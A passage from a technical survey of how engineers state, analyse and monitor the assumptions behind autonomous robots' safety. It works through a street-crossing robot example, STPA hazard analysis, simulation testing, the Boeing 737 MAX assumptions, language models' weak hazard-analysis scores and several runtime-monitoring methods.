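The small share of assumptions about sensing and perception is worrying because safety was the most common guarantee in these papers, and safe behaviour usually depends on what the machine detects. That share was even smaller for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. A robot proven to stop for every pedestrian it detects could still hit one it misses. If nobody has stated how many pedestrians the detector may miss, an engineer who fits a different camera has no figure to check it against.

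Some papers state their assumptions precisely enough to check. For example, one safety guarantee in the survey holds only if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing, which an engineer can check against the sensor's log.

The sample consists of research papers, and engineers who build products may record more than researchers publish. Li and colleagues also warn that their search terms probably favoured papers about modelling and that page limits may explain some omissions. Their broadest tag, for the way a model simplifies the system, accounts for 35.5% of the total and may include some assumptions that are really about perception.

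A count of stated assumptions also leaves out most of the implicit ones. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, define the hidden assumptions of a software requirement $R$ as

$$A(R) = W(R) \setminus E(R)$$

Here $W(R)$ is everything a competent software architect would have to assume or satisfy to implement the requirement correctly, $E(R)$ is the part that the requirement states, and $\setminus$ means "without". For example, if the requirement is "the robot shall cross when no cars are nearby", $W(R)$ includes how near counts as nearby and how long a crossing takes, but neither is in $E(R)$. Listing $W(R)$ is the hard part, because $E(R)$ can be read directly from the requirement.

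### Hazard analysis of a control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method of hazard analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its premise, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, is that most accidents in complex systems with a lot of software begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. Analysts need a description of the system and a list of the losses they want to prevent. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the method in four steps, which look like this for the crossing robot:

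1. Analysts define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is an injury. One hazard is that the robot is in the path of a car, and another is that it blocks the way for pedestrians.
2. They draw the control structure. The robot's software is the controller, which sends the wheels the command "cross". The sensors report back whether they detect a car.
3. They consider how each command could be unsafe.
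4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command.

In the third step, analysts go through the ways in which a command can go wrong:

| Command "cross" | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| Missing | The robot stays at the kerb and blocks a ramp, so a wheelchair user has to go round it in the road. |
| Given at the wrong moment | The robot sets off while a car is approaching. |
| Given too late | The robot sets off several seconds after it last checked for cars. |
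| Stopped too soon | The robot halts in the middle of the street. |

The fourth step reveals the assumptions. Suppose a car is approaching beyond the range of the robot's sensors, so the robot starts to cross. The street is 12 metres wide and the robot travels at 2 metres per second, so it needs six seconds to cross. A car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. The rule "cross when no cars are nearby" therefore assumes that the sensors can detect a car 83 metres away, which may be false in fog or when a parked van blocks their view.

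Analysts turn this into a constraint that the robot must not set off unless its sensors can detect cars at least 83 metres away. If they add a visibility sensor to enforce it, they must repeat the analysis, because they have changed the control structure and the new sensor can fail too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that a control structure can also include training, human oversight and government regulation. For the crossing robot, analysts could add the remote staff who answer its requests and consider what happens if an answer comes late.

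Even a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce lists of 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. A modest effort can still be worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this is a judgement made in hindsight.

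STPA requires analysts to explain why the robot might not detect a car, but they still have to think of fog themselves. They may also leave something out of the control structure. If they omit the phone app that customers use to summon the robot from across the street, nobody will examine the app's commands.

### Defining an operational design domain

The 83-metre constraint can become part of the robot's *operational design domain*, the stated set of operating conditions in which its designers intend it to work. To define one, designers take the conditions that came up in hazard analysis and testing, set a limit for each and record the reason. Part of the result might be:

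| Condition | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of the street | At most 50 km/h | A car covers 83 m during a crossing |
| Distance at which the sensors detect cars | At least 85 m | 83 m plus a small margin |
| Width of the street | At most 12 m | The robot needs six seconds |

Any condition missing from the table is allowed by default. The table doesn't restrict the road surface, so an icy street is inside the domain even if nobody has tested the robot on ice. A listed condition can also differ from the one that matters. The table restricts the street's speed limit, but safety depends on how fast people drive. A car at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in six seconds, so the table relies on the unstated assumption that drivers obey the limit.

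*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a contract for each learned component. The contract would list the assumptions under which the component should work, such as its operational design domain, the quality of its sensors and the longest acceptable delay. It would also list the properties that the component's output should have when those assumptions hold. Engineers would revise the contract whenever the model, its training data or its domain changed. An assumption is most useful if the robot can check it while running, for instance by estimating how far it can see.

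### Searching for failures in simulation

Even a short list of conditions allows more combinations than people can test by hand. Engineers can instead give a program a simulator, a range for every condition and a property that the agent should satisfy, and have it search for a violation. They call this *falsification*. The program needs a score for how close each run came to failure. For the crossing robot, this could be the distance to spare, $d - 6v$, where $d$ is the distance in metres at which the sensors detect a car and $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. A search might go like this:

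| Run | Detection distance (m) | Car's speed (m/s) | Distance to spare (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 140 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 80 | 15 | −10 |

After each run, the program keeps changes that reduce the distance to spare, and it finds a failure on the fourth run. *Adaptive stress testing* treats the search as an MDP. A solver chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, and earns more reward for failures that are more likely in practice.

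Falsification shows that an agent can fail but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, engineers simulate the agent under randomly drawn conditions and count the failures. If $n$ independent random simulations all succeed, they can conclude with confidence $c$ that the success rate is at least $(1-c)^{1/n}$. For example, if all of 1,000 simulations succeed, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the success rate is at least 99.3%.

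Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, measured how far designers can reduce testing by using what they know about a system's sensors. They simulated a car with automatic emergency braking that follows another car and estimates the distance between them as the median of radar, laser and camera readings. The researchers assumed that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera had no guarantee.

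When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too. Vin and colleagues proved this with the proof checker Lean. They described the possible traffic scenes in Scenic, a programming language for generating random scenes, and both guarantees applied in 35% of them. That left only the other 65% to simulate. If tests showed that the distance estimate was accurate in at least 93% of those, the bound for all scenes would be

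$$0.35 \times 1 + 0.65 \times 0.93 \approx 0.95$$

After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could guarantee, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Ordinary testing of the whole system for the same time gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, and their method passed 91.55% within 15 minutes. In a second case, a drone flying along a wall in the wind, their method gave a bound of 99.81% and ordinary testing gave 99.61%. The method gives designers stronger evidence for the same amount of computing, but it doesn't make the car or the drone safer.

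These figures apply to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The sensors in the braking example are simple programs that add errors to the true distance. The result also depends on the mix of scenes in the Scenic program. If real roads have rain more often than the program's scenes do, the 94.59% no longer applies, just as the crossing robot's failure rate changed when it moved to the foggy harbour town.

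### Computing the weakest assumption

A search produces individual failures. For a simple enough model, designers can calculate exactly which conditions are safe. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of all environments that the model can represent, and $G$ the property that the system should have. The *weakest assumption* is

$$A_w = \{\, e \in \mathcal{E} : \text{the system satisfies } G \text{ in } e \,\}$$

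$A_w$ is the weakest assumption that guarantees $G$ because it rules out only unsafe environments. Any assumption that allows only environments in $A_w$ also guarantees $G$, but it may rule out some safe ones.

For the crossing robot, let $G$ be the property that no car has to slow down for it. A car that the sensors have not detected is at least $d$ metres away and takes at least $d/v$ seconds to arrive. The robot needs six seconds, so the weakest assumption is

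$$d \ge 6v$$

The operational design domain in the table is stricter than this, since it forbids crossing when the detection distance is below 85 metres. In fog that reduces the distance to 60 metres, the robot could still safely cross streets where cars travel at up to 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. If the model is right, the designers could use this calculation to let the robot work on more days without adding risk.

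The median in the braking example also works under a weaker condition than the one Vin and colleagues used. It is accurate as long as no two sensors err in the same direction by more than the permitted error. In their simulation, a failing radar reads too high and a failing laser reads too low. If the true distance is 30 metres and the radar reads 45, the laser 12 and the camera 30.5, the median is 30.5, even though two sensors have failed. To include this case in a proof, however, the designers would need a guarantee of the camera's accuracy.

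Two lines of algebra are enough to find the assumption for the crossing robot. If a model has a finite number of states, an algorithm can work backwards from the violations and rule out the environment behaviour that leads to them. This soon becomes impractical as models grow. Even the simplified braking system involves a kind of arithmetic for which no algorithm can settle every question, so Vin and colleagues had to write some of the proofs by hand. They list automatically deriving component contracts from a system's overall requirements as future work.

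### The Boeing 737 MAX

Designers can identify a hazard, list their assumptions about it and run a test, and still not test the assumption that matters. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how this happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after takeoff from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one sensor read too high, by about 20 degrees on the first and 59 on the second, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

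Boeing had considered the hazard that MCAS might activate when it should not. It had classed it as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", partly because of four assumptions about pilots:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- This does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
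- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a flight simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser on the tail move as MCAS would have moved it, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. The test pilots could notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping and the control column getting heavier. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

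The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew with the same fault had switched off the electric trim and flown on by hand, so the fault was survivable. But the NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and never matched Boeing's assumptions. More simulator runs of the same kind could not have revealed the effect of the warnings.

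The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to require that Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that may accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond to it quickly and correctly. It also called for better methods of testing such assumptions, rules requiring manufacturers to use those methods, and cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. A study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

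### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA and similar methods take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using language models for part of the work. The early results were poor. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation from MIT, ChatGPT lists failures of a satellite's components instead of the dangerous states of the whole satellite that the method requires.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced for car manufacturers. All the cases concerned unintended acceleration. Most scores for naming the people at risk were above 0.9 out of 1, but no model scored above 0.2 for describing the chain of events that leads to harm. The best score for assigning the official risk class was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a few simple rules did better than 5 of the 18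 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to reason step by step, the models wrongly put 41.0% of safety-critical cases in the lowest class, up from 14.9%.

The models often left out conditions such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one example, the engineers' description has the car on a downhill road, while the model's has it on a straight road. The printed scenario does not mention a slope, so the engineers may have added it from experience. If so, the model missed the kind of factor that a hazard analysis should supply.

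*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four models on HAZOP, a hazard analysis method common in chemical plants. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid, according to Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026). Simply asking a model to list hazards also produces answers that are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*.

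Language models do better on related tasks. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), evaluators rated a model's software requirements as better aligned with what was needed than a human expert's. The HiddenLens system combines two kinds of language model to look for hidden assumptions in written requirements. About 81% of the assumptions it identified matched human annotations, and it found about 78% of the assumptions the annotators had listed. The 78% figure does not account for assumptions that all the annotators missed.

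*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a model that misses many hazards can still help if it finds some that people overlook. Suppose an analyst finds 80% of hazards and a model finds 40%. If their misses are independent, together they miss $0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$, compared with 20% for the analyst alone. If the model finds only hazards the analyst would find anyway, they still miss 20%.

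Siddique warns that analysts may find fewer hazards if they read the model's list first. They may adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for new ones, and doubt hazards it did not list. If this lowered the share of hazards the analyst finds from 80% to 65%, the two together would miss $0.35 \times 0.6 = 21\%$, slightly more than the 20% the analyst would miss alone. Siddique therefore recommends that people and the model work separately before a lead analyst combines their results. Siddique bases this argument on well-established research into how people rely on automation, but the figures are estimates, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in hazard analysis.

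It also matters whether anyone can check the model's work. Vin and colleagues used Claude Code to write the proofs for their drone in a few minutes, and Lean would have rejected an invalid proof. But no program can confirm that a list of hazards is complete.

### Adding what nobody described

Suppose wet leaves make the crossing robot's wheels slip, so it needs nine seconds to cross instead of six. The correct condition is now $d \ge 9v$, so on a 50 km/h street the robot must detect a car 125 metres away. Calculating the weakest assumption cannot reveal this, because six seconds is a constant in the model. A simulation search can find the problem only if wheel grip is a variable. Designers who write an operational design domain may think of road surfaces, particularly if they work through a checklist of weather and road conditions. In an STPA, analysts have to explain how the robot could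 still be in the street when a car arrives, and slipping wheels are one of the more obvious answers.

This is a good reason to start with hazard analysis and use its results in the other methods. Once grip is a variable in the simulator, a search may show that wet leaves are dangerous mainly in light fog on fast streets, a combination that analysts could easily overlook.

Describing the conditions in advance is harder when users can ask an agent for anything. *ARGOS* (2026) notes that hazard analysis with language models usually starts from a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but users of newer robots give open-ended instructions. It proposes reasoning from attributes instead. An analyst who has recorded that a jar is sealed and that a stove heats things can foresee an explosion even if nobody listed "heat a sealed jar" as a task. Attributes cover many more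 situations than a list of functions, but someone still has to decide which ones to record.

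## Monitoring assumptions during operation

The crossing robot's operational design domain allows it to set off only if its sensors can detect a car at least 85 metres away. That condition may hold at noon and fail at dusk, so the robot has to check it while it works. A program that does this is a *runtime monitor*. Some monitors test assumptions that designers have listed. Others compare events with the predictions of the agent's model, or look for inputs unlike the training data, so they can detect some problems that nobody listed.

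### Assumption-alignment tracking

In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (2022), Gautam, Whiting and colleagues introduced *assumption-alignment tracking*, a method for forecasting a robot's success from a list of assumptions. "Alignment" means the fit between the robot's decision-making algorithms and its hardware, task and surroundings. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023), Cao, Gautam and colleagues refined the method and tested it on two more robots.

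Designers first list what each algorithm assumes. The original test robot, which drives to a charger in simulation, has three algorithms. A mapper builds a map from an overhead camera, a planner finds a path, and a controller drives the wheels. The mapper assumes, among other things, that the camera image is up to date and that only the charger is red. The planner assumes that only the robot moves, and the controller assumes that the robot goes straight when it should. The list also includes assumptions about results, for instance that the map stays consistent and that the robot keeps getting closer to the charger.

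The designers then write two kinds of program:

- An *alignment checker* tests one assumption, such as whether the robot is moving at the expected speed.
- A *progress checker* measures how the task is going, for example by the share of the distance covered so far. It can reveal trouble caused by an assumption that nobody listed, though not which one.

Noise can make an alignment checker give a wrong result for a moment, so the robot smooths the results over time. If $v_k(t)$ is the result of checker $k$ at time $t$, its smoothed score is

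$$f_k(t) = \lambda f_k(t-1) + (1-\lambda)\,v_k(t)$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ at 0.3. Suppose a checker returns 1 when its assumption holds and 0 when it does not, and the score has settled at 1. A single 0 lowers the score to 0.3, and if the next result is 1, the score rises to 0.79. Three zeros in a row would lower it from 1 to 0.027. A brief glitch therefore fades quickly, while a lasting violation shows up within a few steps. Progress checkers already combine many observations, so they need no smoothing.

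To turn the scores into a forecast, the robot uses records of earlier runs, including runs with faults. For every recorded moment it stores the scores and a factor $\eta$, which compares the time the robot really still needed with the time it had planned:

$$\eta = \frac{T-t}{C}$$

$T$ is the run's total time, $t$ is the time elapsed at that moment, and $C$ is the planned remaining time, calculated as if every assumption held. A factor of 2 means the rest of the run took twice as long as planned.

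During a new run, the robot looks for the recorded moments whose scores are most similar to its present ones. In the first study it used the 15 closest. Engineers call this a *nearest-neighbour* estimate. Each neighbour supplies a factor, and with it a prediction:

$$\text{predicted total time} = t + C \times \eta$$

Suppose 60 seconds have elapsed, the planner estimates that another 100 remain, and a neighbour has a factor of 1.8. The predicted total is $60 + 100 \times 1.8 = 240$ seconds. If the limit is 220 seconds, this neighbour predicts failure, and only neighbours with a factor of 1.6 or less predict success. The robot gives closer neighbours more weight, and the weights sum to 1. If the neighbours that predict success have a total weight of 0.3, the robot's estimated chance of finishing in time is 30%.

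The 2022 version multiplied the total predicted time, including the time already elapsed, by the factor. The later formula makes more sense because a fault cannot lengthen the part of a run that is over.

### Three case studies

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three robots:

| | Navigation | Maze | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Simulated, with an overhead camera | Simulated, able to sense only its own cell and those next to it | A real Sawyer arm with a ceiling camera |
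| Task | Reach the charger within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the map | Reach the goal within a set number of steps and collisions | Arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds |
| What the researchers varied | Camera noise and distortion, wheel speed and sideways drift | The robot's assumptions about walls, actions, rewards and how reliably it moves | Camera hue, saturation, exposure and brightness |
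| Training runs | 82, on two maps | Runs with at most one false assumption | 30 |
| Test runs | 82, on two other maps | Runs with two false assumptions | 30 |

In all three studies, the estimated chance of success was on average much lower in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded, and the difference appeared early.

In the navigation study, the robot took longer when its checkers detected more violations per unit of time. The correlations on the four maps were 0.778, 0.874, 0.802 and 0.890, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. These are strong, but the study introduced the faults deliberately, and every fault affected the camera or the wheels, which the checkers covered well. A problem that no checker covers could slow the robot without raising the violation count.

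Alignment checkers gave earlier warning than progress checkers, especially in the first half of the navigation and block tasks. A robot with a noisy camera can detect the noise before it moves, whereas its average speed is informative only after it has driven for a while. The maze robot took longer to produce a useful forecast because it had to travel to find out whether the walls were where it assumed.

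The difference also mattered when conditions changed during a run. When the researchers added camera noise after 60 seconds of normal driving, the forecast from alignment checkers fell at once. The forecast from progress checkers stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well. In the reverse test, the camera image was noisy for the first 60 seconds and then became clear, and the progress forecast was just as slow to recover.

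### Where the method failed

In one test, the researchers damaged the navigation robot's wheel so that the robot drove in circles when it tried to go straight. The drift was at least twice as strong as in any training run. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot still predicted that it would arrive in time, and the estimate began to fall only much later. A nearest-neighbour estimate always uses the closest training runs, however different they are from the current one. Here those runs had milder faults, so the factors taken from them were too low.

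In one run of the block-arranging robot, a person spent the first minute moving each block just before the arm could grasp it. The robot had a checker for the assumption that nothing else moves the blocks, but the checker did not work properly and missed the violation. The alignment forecast therefore predicted success while the robot was making no progress. The forecasts that used progress checkers predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

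The maze robot had no alignment checker for collisions. At step 15 the researchers added walls near the robot, and an alignment checker detected them one step later. The alignment forecast dropped for only two steps, then recovered because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. The robot hit walls repeatedly from step 29, but the alignment forecast did not respond until step 36. A separate forecast, based on a progress checker that counted collisions, fell sharply. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of checker.

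The method also takes a lot of work. The navigation robot's three algorithms needed about 1,100 lines of code, and the monitoring needed over 2,700. Some assumptions, such as that the camera was in the right place, were too hard to check. A few checkers could be enough, since the researchers found that those for the sensors alone separated successes from failures well once 5% of the task was done. But this was the study in which every fault affected the camera or the wheels, so the result is weak evidence about which checkers another robot could do without. Cao and colleagues suggest that common robot software could come with a list of its assumptions and matching checkers, so that each team would not have to write its own.

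### Assessing the forecast itself

The damaged wheel caused an overconfident forecast, but a robot could in principle detect that its forecast was unreliable. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second model that estimates the probability that the first model's forecast is right. It uses four quantities: the average distance to the nearest neighbours, the confidence of the first forecast, the time used so far as a share of the predicted total, and the share of the task completed.

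They measured how well a model ranks cases, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A model that predicts an 80% chance of success for runs that succeed only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 20 percentage points.

| | Navigation: ranking | Navigation: calibration error | Blocks: ranking | Blocks: calibration error |
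|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First forecast with extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First forecast, rescaled by a standard method | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The ranking scores are not strictly comparable, because the first forecast is scored on how well it separates successful runs from failed ones, and the second-level assessment on how well it separates right forecasts from wrong ones. An operator could use both, for instance by trusting a forecast of success only if the second model rates it as reliable. In the navigation task, however, giving the first model more data produced the highest ranking score, and in both tasks rescaling the first model's probabilities with a standard method reduced calibration error about as much as the second model did.

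The distance to the neighbours is the quantity most relevant to the damaged wheel. On its own, it predicted poorly whether a forecast was right, but adding it to the other three quantities raised the ranking score from 0.913 to 0.939 for navigation and from 0.912 to 0.948 for blocks. The three researchers reported no separate test on faults more severe than those in training, so it is unclear whether their model would have detected the damaged wheel.

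### Comparing events with the model's predictions

An agent with a model of its task can be monitored without a list of assumptions, because the model implies what the agent should observe. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes an agent that simulates the task before starting it and stores a probability distribution of what it should observe at each step. During the task, the agent compares each observation with the distribution for that step.

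The comparison uses a *surprise index*, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. For an observation $e$ it is

$$SI(e) = \sum_{e'\,:\,p(e')<p(e)} p(e')$$

An index near 1 means an ordinary observation and an index near 0 a very surprising one. Suppose a robot's model makes these predictions about how many craters will be in view at the next step:

| Craters in view | Probability | Surprise index if observed |
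|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 |

Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so three craters would trigger a new assessment and two would not. If the model is accurate and the observations vary continuously, the index still falls below 0.05 by chance in 5% of comparisons. A robot that compares two such quantities at each of 50 steps can then expect about five false triggers. These do little harm, because a trigger only makes the robot run its simulations again from its current position.

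Those simulations produce an *outcome assessment*. Israelsen and colleagues developed this as one of five indicators of an agent's competence, alongside the solver quality indicator. A person first sets a standard, such as the lowest acceptable reward. The agent simulates the task many times and calculates how far the results lie above or below that standard. The size of the margin matters as well as the chance of success. Suppose 60 of 100 simulated doughnut deliveries beat the standard by 100 points and 40 miss it by 1000. The average gain is $0.6 \times 100 = 60$ and the average shortfall is $0.4 \times 1000 = 400$. One simple score is the gain as a share of the two together:

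$$\frac{60}{60+400} \approx 0.13$$

If the failures missed the standard by only 100 points, the score would be 0.6, although the chance of success would still be 60%.

Conlon and colleagues tested the combination in a simulated delivery task on a 50-by-50 grid. A robot could deliver to any of three places, and had to avoid craters and dust that disturbed its movement. They compared a robot that assessed its chances only at the start, one that reassessed them after a surprise, and one that chose its destination at random. The first two chose the destination with the best outcome assessment. Each robot made 100 attempts with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved at step 10 without its knowledge. With fixed obstacles, the two robots that assessed their chances made significantly more deliveries than the random one and did not differ significantly from each other. When the obstacles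 moved, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the others.

The paper gives no rates of missed or false triggers. Its test was also favourable, because the robot monitored the number of craters and dust zones in view, which were what the researchers changed. A worn wheel would not have affected either count. Somebody still has to choose which predictions to compare, and that choice rests on assumptions about what may go wrong.

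Conlon and colleagues criticise assumption tracking for detecting degradation without predicting whether it will affect the task. Gautam and colleagues do use their checks to estimate the chance of success, so the criticism applies only to a simple count of violations. Both methods therefore make forecasts, but from different sources. Conlon and colleagues use simulation, which can cover a combination of conditions that the robot has never met, as long as the model includes them. The records of past runs used by Gautam and colleagues capture effects that nobody modelled, but only under conditions the robot has already experienced.

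### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many learned policies have no model that predicts what should happen next, and nobody can tell right away whether their actions were correct. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that correct answers are often unavailable during operation. Engineers therefore monitor inputs and outputs for changes as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

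A monitor that examines only inputs can detect some kinds of distribution shift but not others. It can detect snow that was absent from the training images and, after enough crossings, a rise in the share made in fog. But if shops start leaving their lights on all night, the monitor cannot detect the change because a lit window looks the same as before.

Monitors usually compare images by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network produces from images, with similar scenes giving similar numbers. Comparing individual pixels works badly because a small movement of the camera changes nearly all of them. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests two detectors that use embeddings. One groups the embeddings from successful runs into clusters and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest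 cluster. The other learns how densely the embeddings occupy each region and treats images from sparse regions as suspect.

The researchers scored the detectors by *F1*, which combines *recall* (the share of real events that a detector finds) and *precision* (the share of its detections that are real). A perfect score is 1. Over three simulated tasks for robot arms, the cluster detector averaged 0.751 and the density detector 0.790. The density detector reached 0.992 when the arm had to pick up an object and place it behind a wall. Neither detector scored above 0.585 when the arm had to sort blocks, so a detector that works almost perfectly on one task may be of little use on another.

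Unfamiliar inputs are also different from dangerous ones. New graffiti on a wall may set off a detector even though it does not affect a crossing. Wet leaves may look so much like dry ones that the robot slips on them without any alarm.

### Runtime checks of operating conditions and rules

A designer who knows which conditions matter can have the robot check them directly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey published in July 2026, recommends that a robot compare its situation with its operational design domain before and throughout each task. The survey argues that a label such as "indoor operation" is too broad for this. The domain should specify details such as tools, loads, supervision and how close people may come, since tests with one gripper do not establish that another is safe.

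The survey also lists what designers should specify for every condition they monitor. For the crossing robot's detection distance, the entries might be:

| To specify | Crossing robot |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The sensors can detect a car at least 85 metres away |
| Signal and update rate | An estimate of visibility, ten times a second |
| Threshold | Any estimate below 85 metres |
| Response and deadline | Stay at the kerb; the result must arrive before the wheels move |
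| Who resolves the alarm | The remote support staff |

If fog arrives three seconds into a six-second crossing, an alarm comes too late to keep the robot off the road. A visibility check at the kerb therefore also relies on the assumption that visibility will stay good for the next six seconds.

Some rules concern the order of events, for example that a robot arm must not release an object until it is above the box. Engineers write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a program checks them step by step. The rules normally refer to variables such as the gripper's position, but a robot that acts directly on camera images may have no such variables.

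Kapoor and colleagues replace the variables with reference images. An engineer expresses "the arm has not grasped the object" by supplying images in which this is true. The monitor treats the condition as true as long as the embedding of the current image is within a set distance of a reference embedding. In one of their examples, the limit is 0.409 and the distances for four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The condition holds for the first three and fails at the fourth, when the arm grasps the object.

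This method averaged an F1 of 0.817 on the three simulated tasks, slightly above the two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. It did better on stacking blocks, but its 0.961 on the pick-and-place task was below the density detector's 0.992. On five recordings of real robots, it averaged 0.813 and got the order of the stages right in four. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged 0.390 on the same recordings, but it is a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

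The choice of distance limit determines how a monitor trades misses against false alarms. In a simulated driving task, Kapoor and colleagues first chose the limit that gave the best F1 for detecting when the vehicle had reached its goal. They then chose a more cautious one using *conformal prediction*, a way of setting thresholds from test data. It works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Collect, say, 99 example runs in which the event occurs.
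2. For each run, record the largest distance from the reference image while the condition was true.
3. Sort the 99 distances and use the 90th smallest as the limit.

In a new run of the same kind, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising the condition the whole time it is true. In the driving task, the cautious limit had these effects, with the last two rows worked out from the researchers' figures:

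| | Best F1 | Cautious limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Misses per 100 real events | 17 | 7 |
| False detections per 100 real events | about 12 | about 25 |

The 90% guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the example runs. If the lighting changes or someone replaces the camera, the distances may shift and the guarantee no longer holds, possibly when the robot most needs its monitor.

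### Estimating risk with a learned model

A monitor can also warn of a violation before it happens. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) considers an automated aircraft that approaches a runway while vehicles move on the ground. Its cameras give only rough positions, so the monitor uses a hidden Markov model to estimate the risk of a collision from a series of uncertain observations. The model describes how the true situation changes and how likely each observation is in each situation.

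The researchers learn this model from recorded runs and give each transition probability as a range instead of a single number. The monitor then calculates the highest risk consistent with the ranges. Suppose a vehicle waited at the edge of the runway in 20 recordings and drove onto it in two of them. A single estimate would be 10%, but with so few examples the range might extend to 30%. If the aircraft should abort its landing when the risk exceeds 20%, a monitor that uses the top of the range raises an alarm, but one that uses the single estimate does not. More data narrow the range, so the monitor's safety margin is largest in situations with the fewest recordings.

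Skurka and colleagues tested their monitor against an ideal one that had the exact probabilities but the same uncertain observations. On all but one of the smaller test problems, their monitor missed fewer dangerous runs than the ideal one at every alarm threshold, with only slightly more false alarms. In one problem, a monitor with single estimates underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the monitor with ranges almost never did. Two monitors that learned to predict risk directly from observations, without a model of the situation, were much less accurate.

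The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers withheld some state variables from the learner. There the monitor with ranges sometimes underestimated the risk. Ranges account for having too few examples of a transition, but not for a variable missing from the state. On the two largest problems, every monitor the researchers managed to test was far from the ideal. They suspect this was partly because violations were much rarer there, leaving few examples to learn from.

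### Why most alarms can be false

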